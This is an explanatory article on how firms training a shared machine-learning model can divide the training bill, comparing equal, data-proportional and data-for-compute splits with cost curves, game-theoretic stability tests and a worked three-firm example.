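# How firms split the cost of training a model together: equal shares, shares by data, and data in exchange for compute

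## What is the bill for joint training, and how could it be divided?

In collaborative training, several organisations train one machine-learning model using data from all of them. Hospitals train disease-prediction models this way, and banks and drug makers have similar projects. A model generally improves with more data, and many organisations have too little to train a good one alone. The training bill is the total cost of producing the joint model, including computers, engineers, lawyers and project management. The members of the coalition (the firms that train together) have to agree on how to divide the bill, and the rule they choose affects which firms join and how much data they bring.

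Firms can combine their data in two ways. With pooling, they copy their data into one database and one party trains a model on it. With federated learning, the data stay with their owners. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) describes a loop in which each member downloads the current model from a central server, trains it on its own data and uploads the resulting changes. The server then combines the changes into a new model for the next round. The loop ends when the model settles or after a set number of rounds. "Cross-silo" means that the participants are organisations, from two to about a hundred of them, rather than millions of phones. *Welfare and Fairness Dynamics in Federated Learning* (Travadi, Peng and colleagues, 2023) sets out the usual method of combining, in which the server weights each member's changes by the amount of data the member trained on. The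 server therefore already has each member's reported amount of data, which is what a split in proportion to data requires.

Interviews give the best picture of who the parties are in practice. For *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people from data-owning organisations, infrastructure platforms and research groups. Every deployment they heard about ran under legal contracts and had a single trusted coordinator, which signed up members, handled the contracts and combined the updates. The coordinator was usually the member leading the consortium, though a platform sometimes took over part of the job. The word "server" covers both the machine and the party running it, which may be a neutral agent or a business with its own interests. Members may also compete with each other, and *Advances and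 Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) notes that they might then worry about rivals that contribute less and receive the same model.

### What there is to pay for

Each member incurs some costs on its own premises. Travadi and colleagues calculate a member's cost per round as the number of new samples collected times a unit cost, plus the number of local training steps times the cost per step, plus a fixed amount for communicating with the server. Hasan (2026), in *Stable and Budget-Feasible Coalition Formation for Clustered Federated Learning*, also counts energy, delay and loss of privacy. He separates these from the coordinator's operating cost, which consists of communication, combining the updates and running the finished model as a service. The operating cost is the common bill in the narrow sense, because no particular member owes it until the members agree on a rule for dividing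 it.

Pooling data makes the shared part of the bill large. A pooled project needs a big central database, strong security around it and heavy central computing, according to the *Cost-benefit awareness tool* (2024), a British government guide that the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit produced with the data-protection regulator. Federated learning moves most of the computing to the members and avoids a second copy of the data, but the total cost of computing across all sites can be higher because many machines work separately and less efficiently. According to the guide, members may also disagree about whether the project is worth it, because each carries part of the load itself.

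Computing may well cost less than engineering labour. Kuo and colleagues heard a good deal about the work of building data pipelines and making data consistent before training, such as when one organisation calls "address" what another calls "location". Hospital IT departments refused one team administrator access, and the team expected to send researchers to some sites in person. Staff who can do such work are scarce, and the British guide adds that the software for federated projects is less mature than the software for central ones. Few data owners worried about the amount of computing. One researcher said datasets in his field contain dozens to perhaps the low hundreds of records per institution.

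Privacy techniques can raise the bill. Homomorphic encryption lets the server combine updates without decrypting them, but it requires much more computing and communication. Huang and colleagues rate multi-party computation, in which members exchange secret shares of their inputs, as even more expensive. Differential privacy adds random noise to the updates, which makes the model less accurate, so it reduces what the members get but leaves the bill roughly the same. Two of the platforms interviewed thought homomorphic encryption was too expensive to consider for training, while another did not use such techniques because its collaborations did not require them.

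The bill also includes legal fees. Members can share a legal team, but negotiations tend to take longer when the technology is unfamiliar. The law firm Freshfields notes that if the coalition places a general-purpose model on the European market, the coordinator is typically the "provider" under the EU's AI Act. The cost of meeting the Act's duties therefore also starts out as a common cost.

What an "equal" split means depends on which costs a coalition treats as shared. *A Coopetitive-Compatible Data Generation Framework for Cross-silo Federated Learning* (2025) models organisations that each pay for their own computing and then pay the server the same fee. The training bill, as defined above, includes both costs, so a firm with more data still spends more in total. To equalise the whole bill, the members would first have to add up what each had spent on its own computing, which is not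 trivial. One platform told Kuo and colleagues that even monitoring the use of remote computing and charging the right users was a challenge.

### Three rules for dividing it

In *Strategic Data Sharing between Competitors*, Tsoy and Konstantinov (2023) present a theoretical study of when rival firms gain from sharing data. Their running example is a city with a few taxi companies, each of which could schedule its drivers better by learning from the others' trips. They write that if joint training involves large models, the firms should negotiate how to split the training costs, for example equally among all members or in proportion to the sizes of their datasets. In their analysis of competition and bargaining over data, they assume that training costs are negligible, and they leave those costs to future work.

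For the small medical networks in the interviews, that assumption is probably close to right for computing costs, but it looks less safe for the whole bill. Kuo and colleagues report that cross-silo projects most commonly fail in negotiations between members over issues like infrastructure cost, privacy and incentives. They do not separate the three, so we cannot tell how many projects failed over cost alone.

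Let T be the training bill, m the number of members, nᵢ the data of member i, n the data of all members together, and pᵢ what member i pays. The three rules are then:

- **Equal split:** pᵢ = T/m.
- **Data-proportional split:** pᵢ = T × nᵢ/n.
- **Data-for-compute:** the server pays a fraction s of the bill and receives data, or the use of data, in return. The members divide the remaining (1 − s)T among themselves. If s = 1 they pay no cash at all. A server with a business to run will agree only if the data earn it at least sT.

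Hasan's basic model is an extreme version of data-for-compute. The coordinator sells use of the trained model, keeps the revenue, covers the operating cost and pays the data owners for taking part.

An equal split requires only a count of members, and a data-proportional split requires a count of records. Data-for-compute is harder because someone has to put a price on data. Algorithms can estimate what each member's data contribute, but the organisations in the interviews did not actively consider them. In the one real-world use that came up, academic researchers ran the estimate outside the members' own network. Current networks mostly avoid the problem by admitting members of roughly equal size and asking for roughly equal contributions. When all the nᵢ are the same, T × nᵢ/n equals T/m, so the choice between the first two rules starts to matter only when a large firm and a small one want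 to train together.

### How the bill grows with the data

How much each firm's data add to the bill also matters. For computing, the estimate starts from the rule of thumb that training a language model takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) it processes. Erben, Negele and colleagues explain the six in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025). Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the rule gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, about 6% less than the 4.06 × 10²⁵ given by a detailed count.

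The rule goes back to 2020 and people still use it. In an annex to its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), the European Commission accepts the approximation for some "dense" language models, in which every parameter works on every token. The number of parameters must be well above a twelfth of the number of tokens in the input context. The Commission asks for estimates of training compute accurate to within 30%. In November 2026 *When Does Reasoning Help Entity Disambiguation?* (2026) still called the method standard practice, and *Limite 1B* (2026) used it with the warning that the result is "an estimate, not a measured total".

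Newer model designs have required changes to the rule. In a mixture-of-experts model, only part of the network handles any given token, so N should count only the active parameters. *Sparse Layers are Critical to Scaling Looped Language Models* (2026) also counts a layer once for every time the model reuses it. *Hugging Carbon* (2026) replaces the six with a constant that depends on the architecture. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) makes the strongest criticism. It drops the rule altogether, arguing that it systematically underestimates compute, particularly for mixture-of-experts models, because it ignores operations that involve no parameters. The rule also underestimates the compute for training on very long texts. Some training methods also need a larger "teacher" model, or text that the model generates for itself, and each adds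 a term to the calculation.

The rule is therefore a rough estimate, which is mostly good enough for dividing a bill, because an error that raises everyone's cost by the same factor doesn't change the proportions. It is less reliable for predicting the total, since the server pays for hours of chip time. Erben and colleagues put typical chip utilisation in language-model training at between 20% and 60% of theoretical speed, so two coalitions with the same operation count could face bills that differ threefold.

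If the members settle on a model of fixed size N, each further token costs the same as the last. *The Energy Consumption of Transformer Fine-Tuning* (2026) likewise calculates compute as the amount per token times the number of tokens processed. The bill then follows a linear curve, T(n) = F + cn, where F covers costs that do not depend on data, such as contracts and set-up, c is the cost per unit of data, and n is the amount of data. However, tokens processed are not the same as tokens owned, because a text that the model goes through twice counts twice. In one of the Commission's examples, a developer had 61 billion tokens and ran through them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion. Two members with equal amounts of data therefore add equally to the bill only if the model makes the same number of passes over both.

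A coalition with more data may prefer a bigger model, which makes the bill grow faster. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) splits a model's avoidable error into two terms, A/N^α for having too few parameters (N) and B/D^β for having too little data (D), and addresses how best to spend a fixed amount of compute. At the optimum, αA/N^α = βB/D^β, because otherwise shifting some compute from one side to the other would lower the error. So N should grow as D^(β/α), and compute, which is proportional to N × D, should grow as D^(1 + β/α). If the two terms shrink at the same rate (α = β), model size grows in proportion to the data and compute grows with the square of the data, T(n) = kn², so doubling the data quadruples the bill.

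Developers don't have to follow the squared curve. The Commission's examples include a model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, and another with 600 million parameters trained on 36 trillion. The second is less than a sixth of the size but used about eleven times as much data, presumably because its developer wanted a model that was cheap to run. The squared curve also leaves out fixed costs. The costs of real coalitions probably fall between the squared and linear curves. Small medical networks, which need modest computing but a lot of set-up work, should be close to a linear curve with a large fixed cost F.

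### Three firms with 49 units of data

An invented example shows how the rules compare in money. Firms A, B and C hold 36, 9 and 4 units of data. They do not compete, their data are of the same kind and quality, and each will use the model in its own business. A model trained on n units is worth v(n) = 42(1 − 1/√n) million euros to each user. This value approaches 42 million as the amount of data grows, and the remaining gap halves each time the data quadruple.

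The square root has some theoretical support. Tsoy and Konstantinov cite a standard result that the gap between a classifier's accuracy and the best its type of model could achieve is at most of the order of 1/√n, where n is the number of data points. *Enabling Long-Term Cooperation in Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (2021) likewise assumes an accuracy loss that falls with the square root of the data the members use together. The standard result is only an upper bound, and Tsoy and Konstantinov show that the gap can close as fast as 1/n for easier learning problems, so the exact figures below are only illustrative. The example relies only on early gains being large and later ones small.

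Joint training costs 6.0 million euros on either cost curve. For n units, the linear curve gives a cost of 1.1 + 0.1n million euros, and the squared curve gives 6.0 × (n/49)² million. The table gives all sums in millions of euros, and "net" means the model's value minus its cost.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units of data | 36 | 9 | 4 | 49 |
| Value of the model to each user | 35 | 28 | 21 | 36 |
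| Bill, linear curve | 4.7 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 |
| Bill, squared curve | 3.24 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 6.0 |
| Net when training alone, linear curve | 30.3 | 26.0 | 19.5 | |
| Net when training alone, squared curve | 31.76 | 27.80 | 20.96 | |
| Share of the joint bill, equal split | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Share of the joint bill, data-proportional split | 4.41 | 1.10 | 0.49 | 6.0 |

Before costs, the joint model is worth more to each firm than its own model would be: 1 million more to A, 8 million more to B and 15 million more to C. Practitioners complained to Kuo and colleagues about this pattern, in which the members with the least data stand to gain the most. The three firms in this example are deliberately far less equal than the members of most existing networks, because equal firms would have little to disagree about.

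The two curves give the firms different reasons to cooperate. On the linear curve, training separately would cost them 8.2 million in total. Training jointly saves 2.2 million because they pay the fixed sum once instead of three times. On the squared curve, training separately would cost only 3.48 million, which is 2.52 million less than training jointly, so the firms would cooperate only to get a better model.

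The linear curve can also show what happens when members pay for their own computing. Suppose that the 0.1 million per unit is the cost of members' own computing and the 1.1 million is the server's cost. A then spends 3.6 million on its own computing, B 0.9 million and C 0.4 million. If they also split the server's cost equally, their totals are 3.97, 1.27 and 0.77 million, much closer to the data-proportional split than to the equal one. For each member to pay 2.0 million, B and C together would have to cover the server's whole cost and pay A 1.6 million.

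Economists test a division of costs against several conditions, three of which matter most here. The first, individual rationality, requires that no member be worse off than under its stand-alone option, which is its value, net of cost, from training only on its own data. For member i the condition is v(n) − pᵢ ≥ v(nᵢ) − T(nᵢ). On the linear curve A nets 30.3 million alone, so it will join only if its share of the joint bill is at most 5.7 million. Travadi and colleagues require only that no participant makes a loss, which is a weak test for a firm that could do well by itself. Hasan sets the value of operating alone at zero, but notes that one can subtract any better outside option from what the coalition offers.

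Budget balance means the payments add up to the bill, with no outside subsidy and no surplus. Under data-for-compute, the payments include the server's own. Travadi and colleagues apply the same idea to transfers among members, which must add up to zero. Hasan distinguishes exact balance from weak budget feasibility, which lets the coordinator keep a surplus but not run a loss. A neutral server would normally aim for exact balance, while a commercial one has good reason to prefer the weak form.

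The core extends the stand-alone test from single firms to groups. It is the set of divisions under which no group of members would do better by leaving together. For every group S, the members' combined net gain in the coalition must be at least the |S| × v(n_S) − T(n_S) they could achieve with their own data alone, where |S| is the number of firms in the group and n_S is their data. On the squared curve, A and B without C would have 45 units of data, a bill of 5.06 million and a model worth 35.74 million to each of them, for a combined net gain of 66.42 million. C's data would raise the combined value of their models to 72 million, so they will stay only if they jointly pay no more than 5.58 million. The full coalition's bill is 6.0 million, so C has to pay at least 0.42 million, ten times what it would cost C to train alone.

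## When does an equal split keep every member in?

The main argument for charging every member the same is that every member gets the same model. One firm's use of the model takes nothing away from another's, and an extra copy costs next to nothing. The group can still shut out any firm that doesn't pay, so the model is what economists call a club good. *On the optimality of Shapley value mechanism for funding public excludable goods* (Mazorra, 2023) gives the examples of a park with an entrance fee and a digital platform for subscribers.

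An equal split also requires only a count of members, so nobody has to decide how to weigh the quality of data against its quantity. Young (1985), in *Cost Allocation*, suggests judging a principle of fairness by whether parties with different interests would accept it voluntarily, and a very simple rule probably has an advantage by that test. *Sharing Costs Fairly* (1981), a guide from IIASA, an international research institute in Austria, draws on a trial of several game-theoretic methods on a Swedish water project, but still supports using a single measure such as population in some cases. The more refined methods need information and expertise that the parties may not have.

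If the bill is a fixed sum, the Shapley value also gives equal shares. Under this rule, each member pays the cost it adds on joining, averaged over all the orders in which the coalition could form. With a fixed bill of F, the first member to join adds F and everyone after it adds nothing. Each of the m members comes first in 1/m of the orders, so each pays F/m. On the linear curve of the three-firm example, however, only 1.1 million of the 6.0 million euros is fixed. The other 4.9 million depends on the data, and the Shapley shares of that part are unequal.

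### Members who need different things

Equal shares are harder to defend when members need different amounts of what they share. S. C. Littlechild and G. Owen studied this in 1973 as the airport problem, in which several types of aircraft share a runway and the larger ones need a longer one. Suppose runways just long enough for each of four aircraft would cost 8, 11, 13 and 18 million euros, so a single runway for all four costs 18 million. All four use the first stretch, which costs 8 million, so each pays 2 million. The smallest aircraft does not need the next stretch, which costs 3 million, so the other three pay 1 million each. The two largest split the next 2 million, and the largest pays the last 5 million alone. The totals are 2, 3, 4 and 9 million, which are also the Shapley shares.

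Under an equal split, each aircraft would pay 4.5 million. None would pay less alone, since even the smallest would need a runway costing 8 million. But the three smaller aircraft would pay 13.5 million together, and they could build a runway for all three for 13 million, so the equal split is outside the core.

Joint training resembles the airport problem when one member needs something the others don't. If one hospital insists on homomorphic encryption, the extra cost is like that of the last stretch of runway, and under the airport rule that hospital pays all of it. The same would apply to a member that wants a larger model than the others do.

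We can't use the airport rule to set charges for data, though, because under it members pay for what they need. In the three-firm example, A brings the most data and needs the joint model least. A's data also improve the model for B and C, whereas a large aircraft doesn't improve the runway for a small one.

### Testing cost alone, or cost and benefit

The IIASA guide gives an example of three cities that could build a joint waterworks for 10.6 million dollars. Building separately would cost them 6.5, 4.2 and 1.5 million. An equal split would charge each city 3.53 million, more than twice what the smallest would pay alone. Each city would get the same water either way, so it only needs to compare costs, and the smallest should refuse the equal split.

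Joint training is different because the members get a better model than any of them could build alone. The table shows how the three firms fare under an equal split, in millions of euros. Each pays 2.0 million and nets 34 million.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra value from the joint model | +1.0 | +8.0 | +15.0 |
| Change in cost, linear curve | −2.7 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| Gain from joining, linear curve | 3.7 | 8.0 | 14.5 |
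| Change in cost, squared curve | −1.24 | +1.80 | +1.96 |
| Gain from joining, squared curve | 2.24 | 6.20 | 13.04 |

The equal split is in the core on both curves once we count the benefit as well as the cost. On the linear curve, C pays more than its stand-alone bill of 1.5 million, so the split fails a test based on cost alone, but C still gains 14.5 million overall, the most of the three. On the squared curve, joint training costs more than training separately, so no division of the bill could pass that test, but all three still gain from joining. No pair has a reason to leave, because the best any pair could do on either curve is about 33.4 million each.

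### When a small firm refuses

The equal split easily keeps every firm in here because the model is worth 36 million to each firm and the whole bill is only 6 million. In general, a firm joins if the joint model's extra value, compared with training alone, covers its extra cost. A firm that would lose money training alone would otherwise have no model, so it joins if the joint model is worth at least its share of the bill.

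A small firm may refuse an equal split because it has little use for the model. Suppose C serves a small market, so any model is worth only a fraction as much to C as to A and B. On the squared curve, C refuses once the joint model is worth less than about 4.7 million to it, because at that point its own model would be worth 2.7 million and cost almost nothing. On the linear curve, training alone is too expensive to be a real alternative, so C refuses only when the joint model is worth less than 2.0 million to it.

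When one firm refuses to pay an equal share, the shares of the others rise, which can lead them to refuse too. Mazorra describes a procedure for a fixed cost in which each member states what the good is worth to it. The organiser looks for the largest group whose members all value the good at at least an equal share of the cost, and only that group pays and gets access. Suppose the cost is 6 million and four firms value the model at 3.5, 2.5, 1.8 and 1.4 million. An equal share is 1.5 million, so the fourth firm drops out. The share then rises to 2 million, which is too much for the third firm, and then to 3 million, which is too much for the second. The first firm will not pay 6 million alone, so the model isn't built, even though it would have been worth 9.2 million to the four together.

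Mazorra measures this kind of loss by adding the project's cost to the value that excluded members miss out on. With n members, this total can reach 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n times the lowest possible, or about 2.1 times for four members. No procedure that covers the project's cost and makes honesty the best choice for each member can guarantee a lower ratio. If the organiser had to serve everyone or no one, the worst-case ratio for four members would be at least 3.25, so the other members benefit when the organiser can exclude a firm that places little value on the model.

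A larger bill can also break up the coalition. Suppose every cost on the squared curve rises by the same factor while the values stay the same. When the joint bill reaches about 18.9 million, B and C do better by leaving together. Each would pay 6.3 million in the full coalition but only 0.7 million in a coalition of two. B would not leave alone until the bill reached 26.7 million, so checking only whether each firm would leave by itself would not reveal the problem. A would be much better off paying more than a third of the bill than losing the other two, but an equal split doesn't allow that. On the linear curve, B and C leave together when the joint bill reaches about 42 million.

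### What a new member does to everyone's share

A new member lowers the existing members' shares if it adds less to the bill than each of them currently pays. This is usually true when the fixed cost is large. Under the squared curve it often isn't, because each new member makes everyone's data more expensive to use. The table shows the amounts per member, in millions of euros, for coalitions of firms that each have 9 units of data, like B.

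| Members | Value of the model | Share, linear | Net, linear | Share, squared | Net, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.0 | 2.00 | 26.0 | 0.20 | 27.8 |
| 2 | 32.1 | 1.45 | 30.7 | 0.40 | 31.7 |
| 5 | 35.7 | 1.12 | 34.6 | 1.01 | 34.7 |
| 11 | 37.8 | 1.00 | 36.8 | 2.23 | 35.6 |
| 20 | 38.9 | 0.96 | 37.9 | 4.05 | 34.8 |

On the linear curve, new members are always welcome. But on the squared curve, each new member adds 0.20 million to every member's share of the cost. The twelfth raises the model's value to each member by only 0.18 million, so the first eleven should turn it away.

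Privacy technology can have the same effect even if training itself is cheap. Jiang and Wu, in *Coalition Formation Game in the Cross-Silo Federated Learning System*, assume that members use secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the server see only the sum of their updates. The server's computing for this protocol grows with the square of the number of members, so they set the cost of a coalition S at α|S|² + β|S|, where |S| is the number of members and α and β are constants. An equal share is then α|S| + β, which rises by α with each new member.

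They conclude from this that the coalition of all organisations rarely forms, but they count the model's value only once per coalition, however many members use it. Their example has eight organisations with 7,500 samples each, α = 0.05 and β = 0.2. Each organisation would pay 0.6 in a coalition of eight and 0.4 in a coalition of four. By their formula, the model is worth 3.9 to each member of the larger coalition and 2.2 to each member of the smaller one. (Their published figures of 14.8 and 12.4 appear to omit the formula's logarithm.) After paying its share, each organisation nets 3.3 with eight members and 1.8 with four, so all of them should prefer the full coalition under an equal split.

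The rising share does matter for small entrants. A ninth organisation with 7,500 samples would improve the model by 0.40 for each existing member and cost each of them 0.05. One with 750 samples would improve it by only 0.04, less than it costs them, so they should refuse it. The break-even size is about 930 samples. Under an equal split, then, existing members may reject a small firm that wants to join, although they might accept it if it paid more.

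Jiang and Wu also worry that equal division encourages free-riding, since a member that skips its local training still gets the model and pays no more. The objection is fair, but their remedy doesn't discourage free-riding. They propose charging members in proportion to their contribution, measured for instance by the data each trains on, so a member that contributes nothing would pay nothing. This contradicts the principle they state earlier in the paper, that members who contribute more should pay less.

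### Whether the groups settle down

If firms can move between coalitions, they may never settle into stable groups. In *Quantifying Inefficiency of Fair Cost-Sharing Mechanisms for Sharing Economy*, Chau and Elbassioni (2015) study people who share taxis or hotel rooms and prove that an equal split of cost always allows a stable arrangement, meaning one in which no group could lower every member's cost by leaving to form its own coalition. This is because everyone in a coalition pays the same, so everyone ranks the possible coalitions in the same order. The coalition with the lowest cost per head forms first, its members have no reason to leave, and the rest repeat the process.

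Stable arrangements can still be wasteful. Chau and Elbassioni show that with up to K members per coalition, total cost can be as much as 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K times the minimum, or 1.83 times for coalitions of up to three. They consider only cost, and on that basis the three firms would form the wrong groups. On the linear curve, B and C would pair up at 1.2 million each and leave A to pay 4.7 million, for a total of 7.1 million. The ranking argument also works with benefits included, as long as the model is worth the same to every member. All three firms then rank the full coalition first.

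Hasan tested something similar by training real models. He divided images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, unevenly among four participants, with 800 to 3,200 images each. He made five such divisions, each from a different random seed, and trained models for all 15 possible coalitions. One rule he tried splits a coalition's surplus, which is the value of its model minus all costs, equally among its members. In three of the five divisions, this rule had no stable partition, because someone wanted to move however the participants grouped themselves. A pairwise rule, which pays each member a set amount for every other member it trains with, had a stable partition in all five.

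Hasan's equal rule divides surplus rather than cost, and the difference can be large. Suppose the joint model in the three-firm example were worth only 4 million to C. C would still pay 2.0 million under an equal cost split. An equal surplus split would leave each firm with 23.3 million, so A and B would have to pay the whole bill plus 19.3 million to C. The difference is smaller in the experiment, because Hasan assumes that a coalition's model is worth the same amount to each member. An equal surplus split then amounts to an equal split of the whole bill, including what members spend on their own computing.

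The instability also depends on Hasan's definition of stability, under which a coalition cannot refuse an entrant. Suppose a strong participant has a surplus of 6 alone, a weak one has 2, and together they have 7, which they split equally. The weak one joins the strong one to get 3.5 instead of 2, the strong one leaves to get back to 6, and the weak one follows, so the cycle repeats. If coalitions could refuse entrants, the strong participant would refuse the weak one, and by the ranking argument equal surplus would have had a stable partition on every seed. Real consortia sign contracts with their members, so they can normally refuse entrants.

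The pairwise rule's success is also limited, because its stable partitions involve little joint training. On three seeds every participant trained alone, and on the other two one pair trained together while two participants trained alone. A participant that trains alone under this rule gets back only its costs, and the coordinator keeps the surplus. By Hasan's figures, the coordinator kept 92% and 96% of the surplus on the two seeds with a pair, and it must have kept all of it on the other three.

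A single coalition of all four participants was never the best arrangement, and this matters more for an equal split. Its surplus was on average 26% below the best available, because the participants' images differed so much that a common model performed badly for them. When separate groups can produce more in total than the full coalition, no division of the cost can keep everyone in without an outside subsidy. This problem does not arise in the three-firm example, which assumes that all the data are of the same kind.

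A single case with four participants is enough to show that equal surplus can fail, but three failures out of five are not a reliable estimate of how often it fails in real consortia. Hasan chose four participants so that he could check every possibility. With ten, there would be 1,023 coalitions to train and 115,975 ways to divide the participants into groups. He warns that the results may not carry over to larger groups or other tasks.

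## Does paying in proportion to data penalise the firms that bring the most?

In the three-firm example, a data-proportional split charges firm A 4.41 million of the 6.0 million euros, more than twice its share under an equal split. The argument for this is that A's data cause most of the computing, nine times as much as C's for a model of fixed size. Other organisations also divide shared costs by use. Examples in *Decreasing Serial Cost Sharing under Economies of Scale* (de Frutos, 1998) include universities that allocate computing costs among departments and aviation authorities that base landing fees on aircraft size.

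The rule also gives firms no reason to merge or split up on paper. If B and C became a single firm, it would pay 1.59 million, the same total they pay separately. Under an equal split, the same merger would cut their combined payment from 4.0 to 3.0 million.

Federated learning splits computing costs in proportion to data by default if each firm trains on its own data at its own expense. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced the original method, in which every participant makes the same number of passes over its data in each round. A participant with nₖ examples that makes E passes in batches of B calculates E × nₖ/B updates to the model. With 20 passes and batches of 50, a participant with 600 examples calculates 240 updates, and one with 1,200 calculates 480.

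Not every cost rises with the amount of data a firm has. Each participant sends the server an update whose size depends on the model, so communication costs a small firm about as much as a large one. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) also describes the method with the same number of local steps for every participant. If the batches are the same size too, all members do the same amount of computing, and the default is closer to an equal split.

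### When the share exceeds the stand-alone bill

On the linear curve, T(n) = F + cn, member i pays

(F + cn) × nᵢ/n = F × nᵢ/n + c × nᵢ.

Each firm pays the full cost of processing its own data and a share nᵢ/n of the fixed cost F. Alone it would pay F + cnᵢ, so joining saves it F × (1 − nᵢ/n), which is never negative. The same calculation works for any group of members. The group also gets a model at least as good as the one it could train by itself, so no group can gain by leaving, and the split is in the core.

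This guarantee depends on the average cost per unit of data. A member pays nᵢ × T(n)/n in the group and would pay nᵢ × T(nᵢ)/nᵢ alone, so it pays no more in the group as long as the average cost doesn't rise with the amount of data. *Designing entry-monotone risk-sharing pools* (2026) proves a general version for groups that share risks. When charges are proportional, new entrants never raise an existing member's charge if and only if the cost per unit of weight never rises as the group grows.

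On the squared curve, T(n) = kn², the average cost is kn and the guarantee fails. Member i pays k × n × nᵢ, which is n/nᵢ times the k × nᵢ² it would pay alone. The table shows the effect on the three firms, in millions of euros.

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the joint bill | 4.41 | 1.10 | 0.49 |
| Extra value from the joint model | +1.0 | +8.0 | +15.0 |
| Change in cost, linear curve | −0.29 | −0.90 | −1.01 |
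| Gain from joining, linear curve | 1.29 | 8.90 | 16.01 |
| Change in cost, squared curve | +1.17 | +0.90 | +0.45 |
| Gain from joining, squared curve | −0.17 | 7.10 | 14.55 |

On the squared curve, all three firms pay more than they would alone, but only A gets too little in return, so it leaves. B and C can then only build a much worse model, which loses B 4.8 million and C 5.3 million. They would pay A another 0.17 million to stay, but the rule doesn't allow it.

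A small fixed cost would be enough to keep A in. If 0.37 million of the joint bill were fixed and the rest followed the squared curve, A would break even, because it would have to pay the whole fixed cost if it trained alone. Real projects have fixed costs, so a data-proportional split is probably less likely to drive out the largest firm than the pure squared curve suggests.

Even on the linear curve, A saves the least of the three. De Frutos objects to proportional charges for this reason. In one example, three users demand 3, 9 and 18 units of a service whose total cost is the square root of total demand. Compared with buying alone, the largest user saves about 1.0, while the smallest saves 1.2 and the middle one 1.4, even though the largest does the most to lower the average cost.

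De Frutos's alternative starts with the largest user, who pays the average cost that would apply if everyone demanded as much, and then works down to the smallest. On the linear curve, the three firms pay 3.97, 1.27 and 0.77 million, the same as if each paid for its own computing and they split the server's cost equally. However, a small user can pay more than it would alone. With the same square-root cost and demands of 50 and 3 units, the smaller user pays 2.28 instead of 1.73.

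### A charge on contributed data

The analysis so far assumes that each firm contributes all its data or none. If a firm can choose how much to contribute, the data-proportional split works like a tax on data. Each extra unit raises the contributor's share of the cost, while every member benefits from the better model.

At 49 units, one more unit would make the model worth about 0.061 million more to each firm, or 0.18 million more to all three together. On the linear cost curve, that unit would add 0.1 million to the bill. The three firms together should therefore want to use the extra unit, but a firm that has to pay the whole 0.1 million itself should not.

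To find a member's best contribution, let x be the amount it contributes, n the total including x, and g(n) = T(n)/n the average cost. The marginal value of data to each firm is v′(n), which is 21/n^(3/2) in the example. The member should stop contributing when v′(n) equals the increase in its own payment from one more unit:

- **Fixed fee:** the payment doesn't change, so the member contributes everything it has.
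- **Equal split:** the payment rises by T′(n)/m, so the member stops when v′(n) = T′(n)/m.
- **Data-proportional split:** the payment is x × g(n), so the member stops when v′(n) = g(n) + x × g′(n).

If all m members value the model equally, the equal split leads them to the best total for the group, because each bears 1/m of the cost of another unit and gets 1/m of the benefit. The table shows the contributions at which no firm would gain by changing its own, assuming every firm gets the joint model regardless of what it contributes. "Combined net" is the value to all three firms minus the bill, in millions of euros.

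| Rule and cost curve | From A | From B | From C | Total data | Combined net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split, linear | 36 | 9 | 4 | 49 | 102.0 |
| Data-proportional, linear | 35.3 | 0 | 0 | 35.3 | 100.2 |
| Equal split, squared | any mix | any mix | any mix | 43.7 | 102.2 |
| Data-proportional, squared | 17.9 | 9 | 4 | 30.9 | 101.0 |

Which firms withhold data depends on the cost curve. On the linear curve, a firm that contributes more data also takes over some of the fixed cost from the others. This matters less to A, which already pays most of the fixed cost, so A contributes nearly all its data and the small firms, B and C, contribute none. B and C get a model worth 34.9 million for free, while A pays the full cost and is no better off than if it had trained alone.

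On the squared curve, another unit costs its contributor k × (n + x), so the firm that already contributes the most pays the most for the next unit. When B and C contribute all their data and A holds back half of its own, A nets 33.1 million. That is about 1.0 million more than the best it could do alone, where it would also leave some data out. A firm that loses from contributing everything may therefore stay in the coalition and contribute less.

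The firms lose only 1 to 2 million in total from this withholding, because the model is already good with 30 units of data. The loss would be larger for a harder task. In a small medical network, computing probably costs too little per record to affect how much data members contribute. But if each owner pays to clean and label its own records, that cost has the same effect as a charge on data.

### Tying the model's accuracy to contributions

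Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, find the same kind of free-riding in a more general model. Each agent decides how much data to generate at a constant cost per data point, and its utility is its model's accuracy minus the total cost. They have in mind the cost of producing data, such as labelling or loss of privacy, but a member that pays for its own computing faces the same choice.

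An agent working alone generates data until one more point adds less accuracy than it costs. If everyone gets the joint model unconditionally, only the agent with the lowest cost contributes, and it generates the same amount as it would alone. The others contribute nothing because they already receive more data than they would have generated themselves. A law that made developers of self-driving cars share their data would therefore leave the total amount of data roughly unchanged, because the developers would collect less. Agents also won't jointly attempt a task that is too expensive for any of them to attempt alone.

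They propose giving each agent a model whose accuracy depends on its contribution, without any payments. An agent that contributes no more data than it would generate alone gets only the model that its own data would produce. For each extra data point, the server raises the accuracy by slightly more than the point costs, so the agent keeps contributing until its model is as accurate as the full joint model. In equilibrium every agent gets the full model, and the server never has to hand over a worse one.

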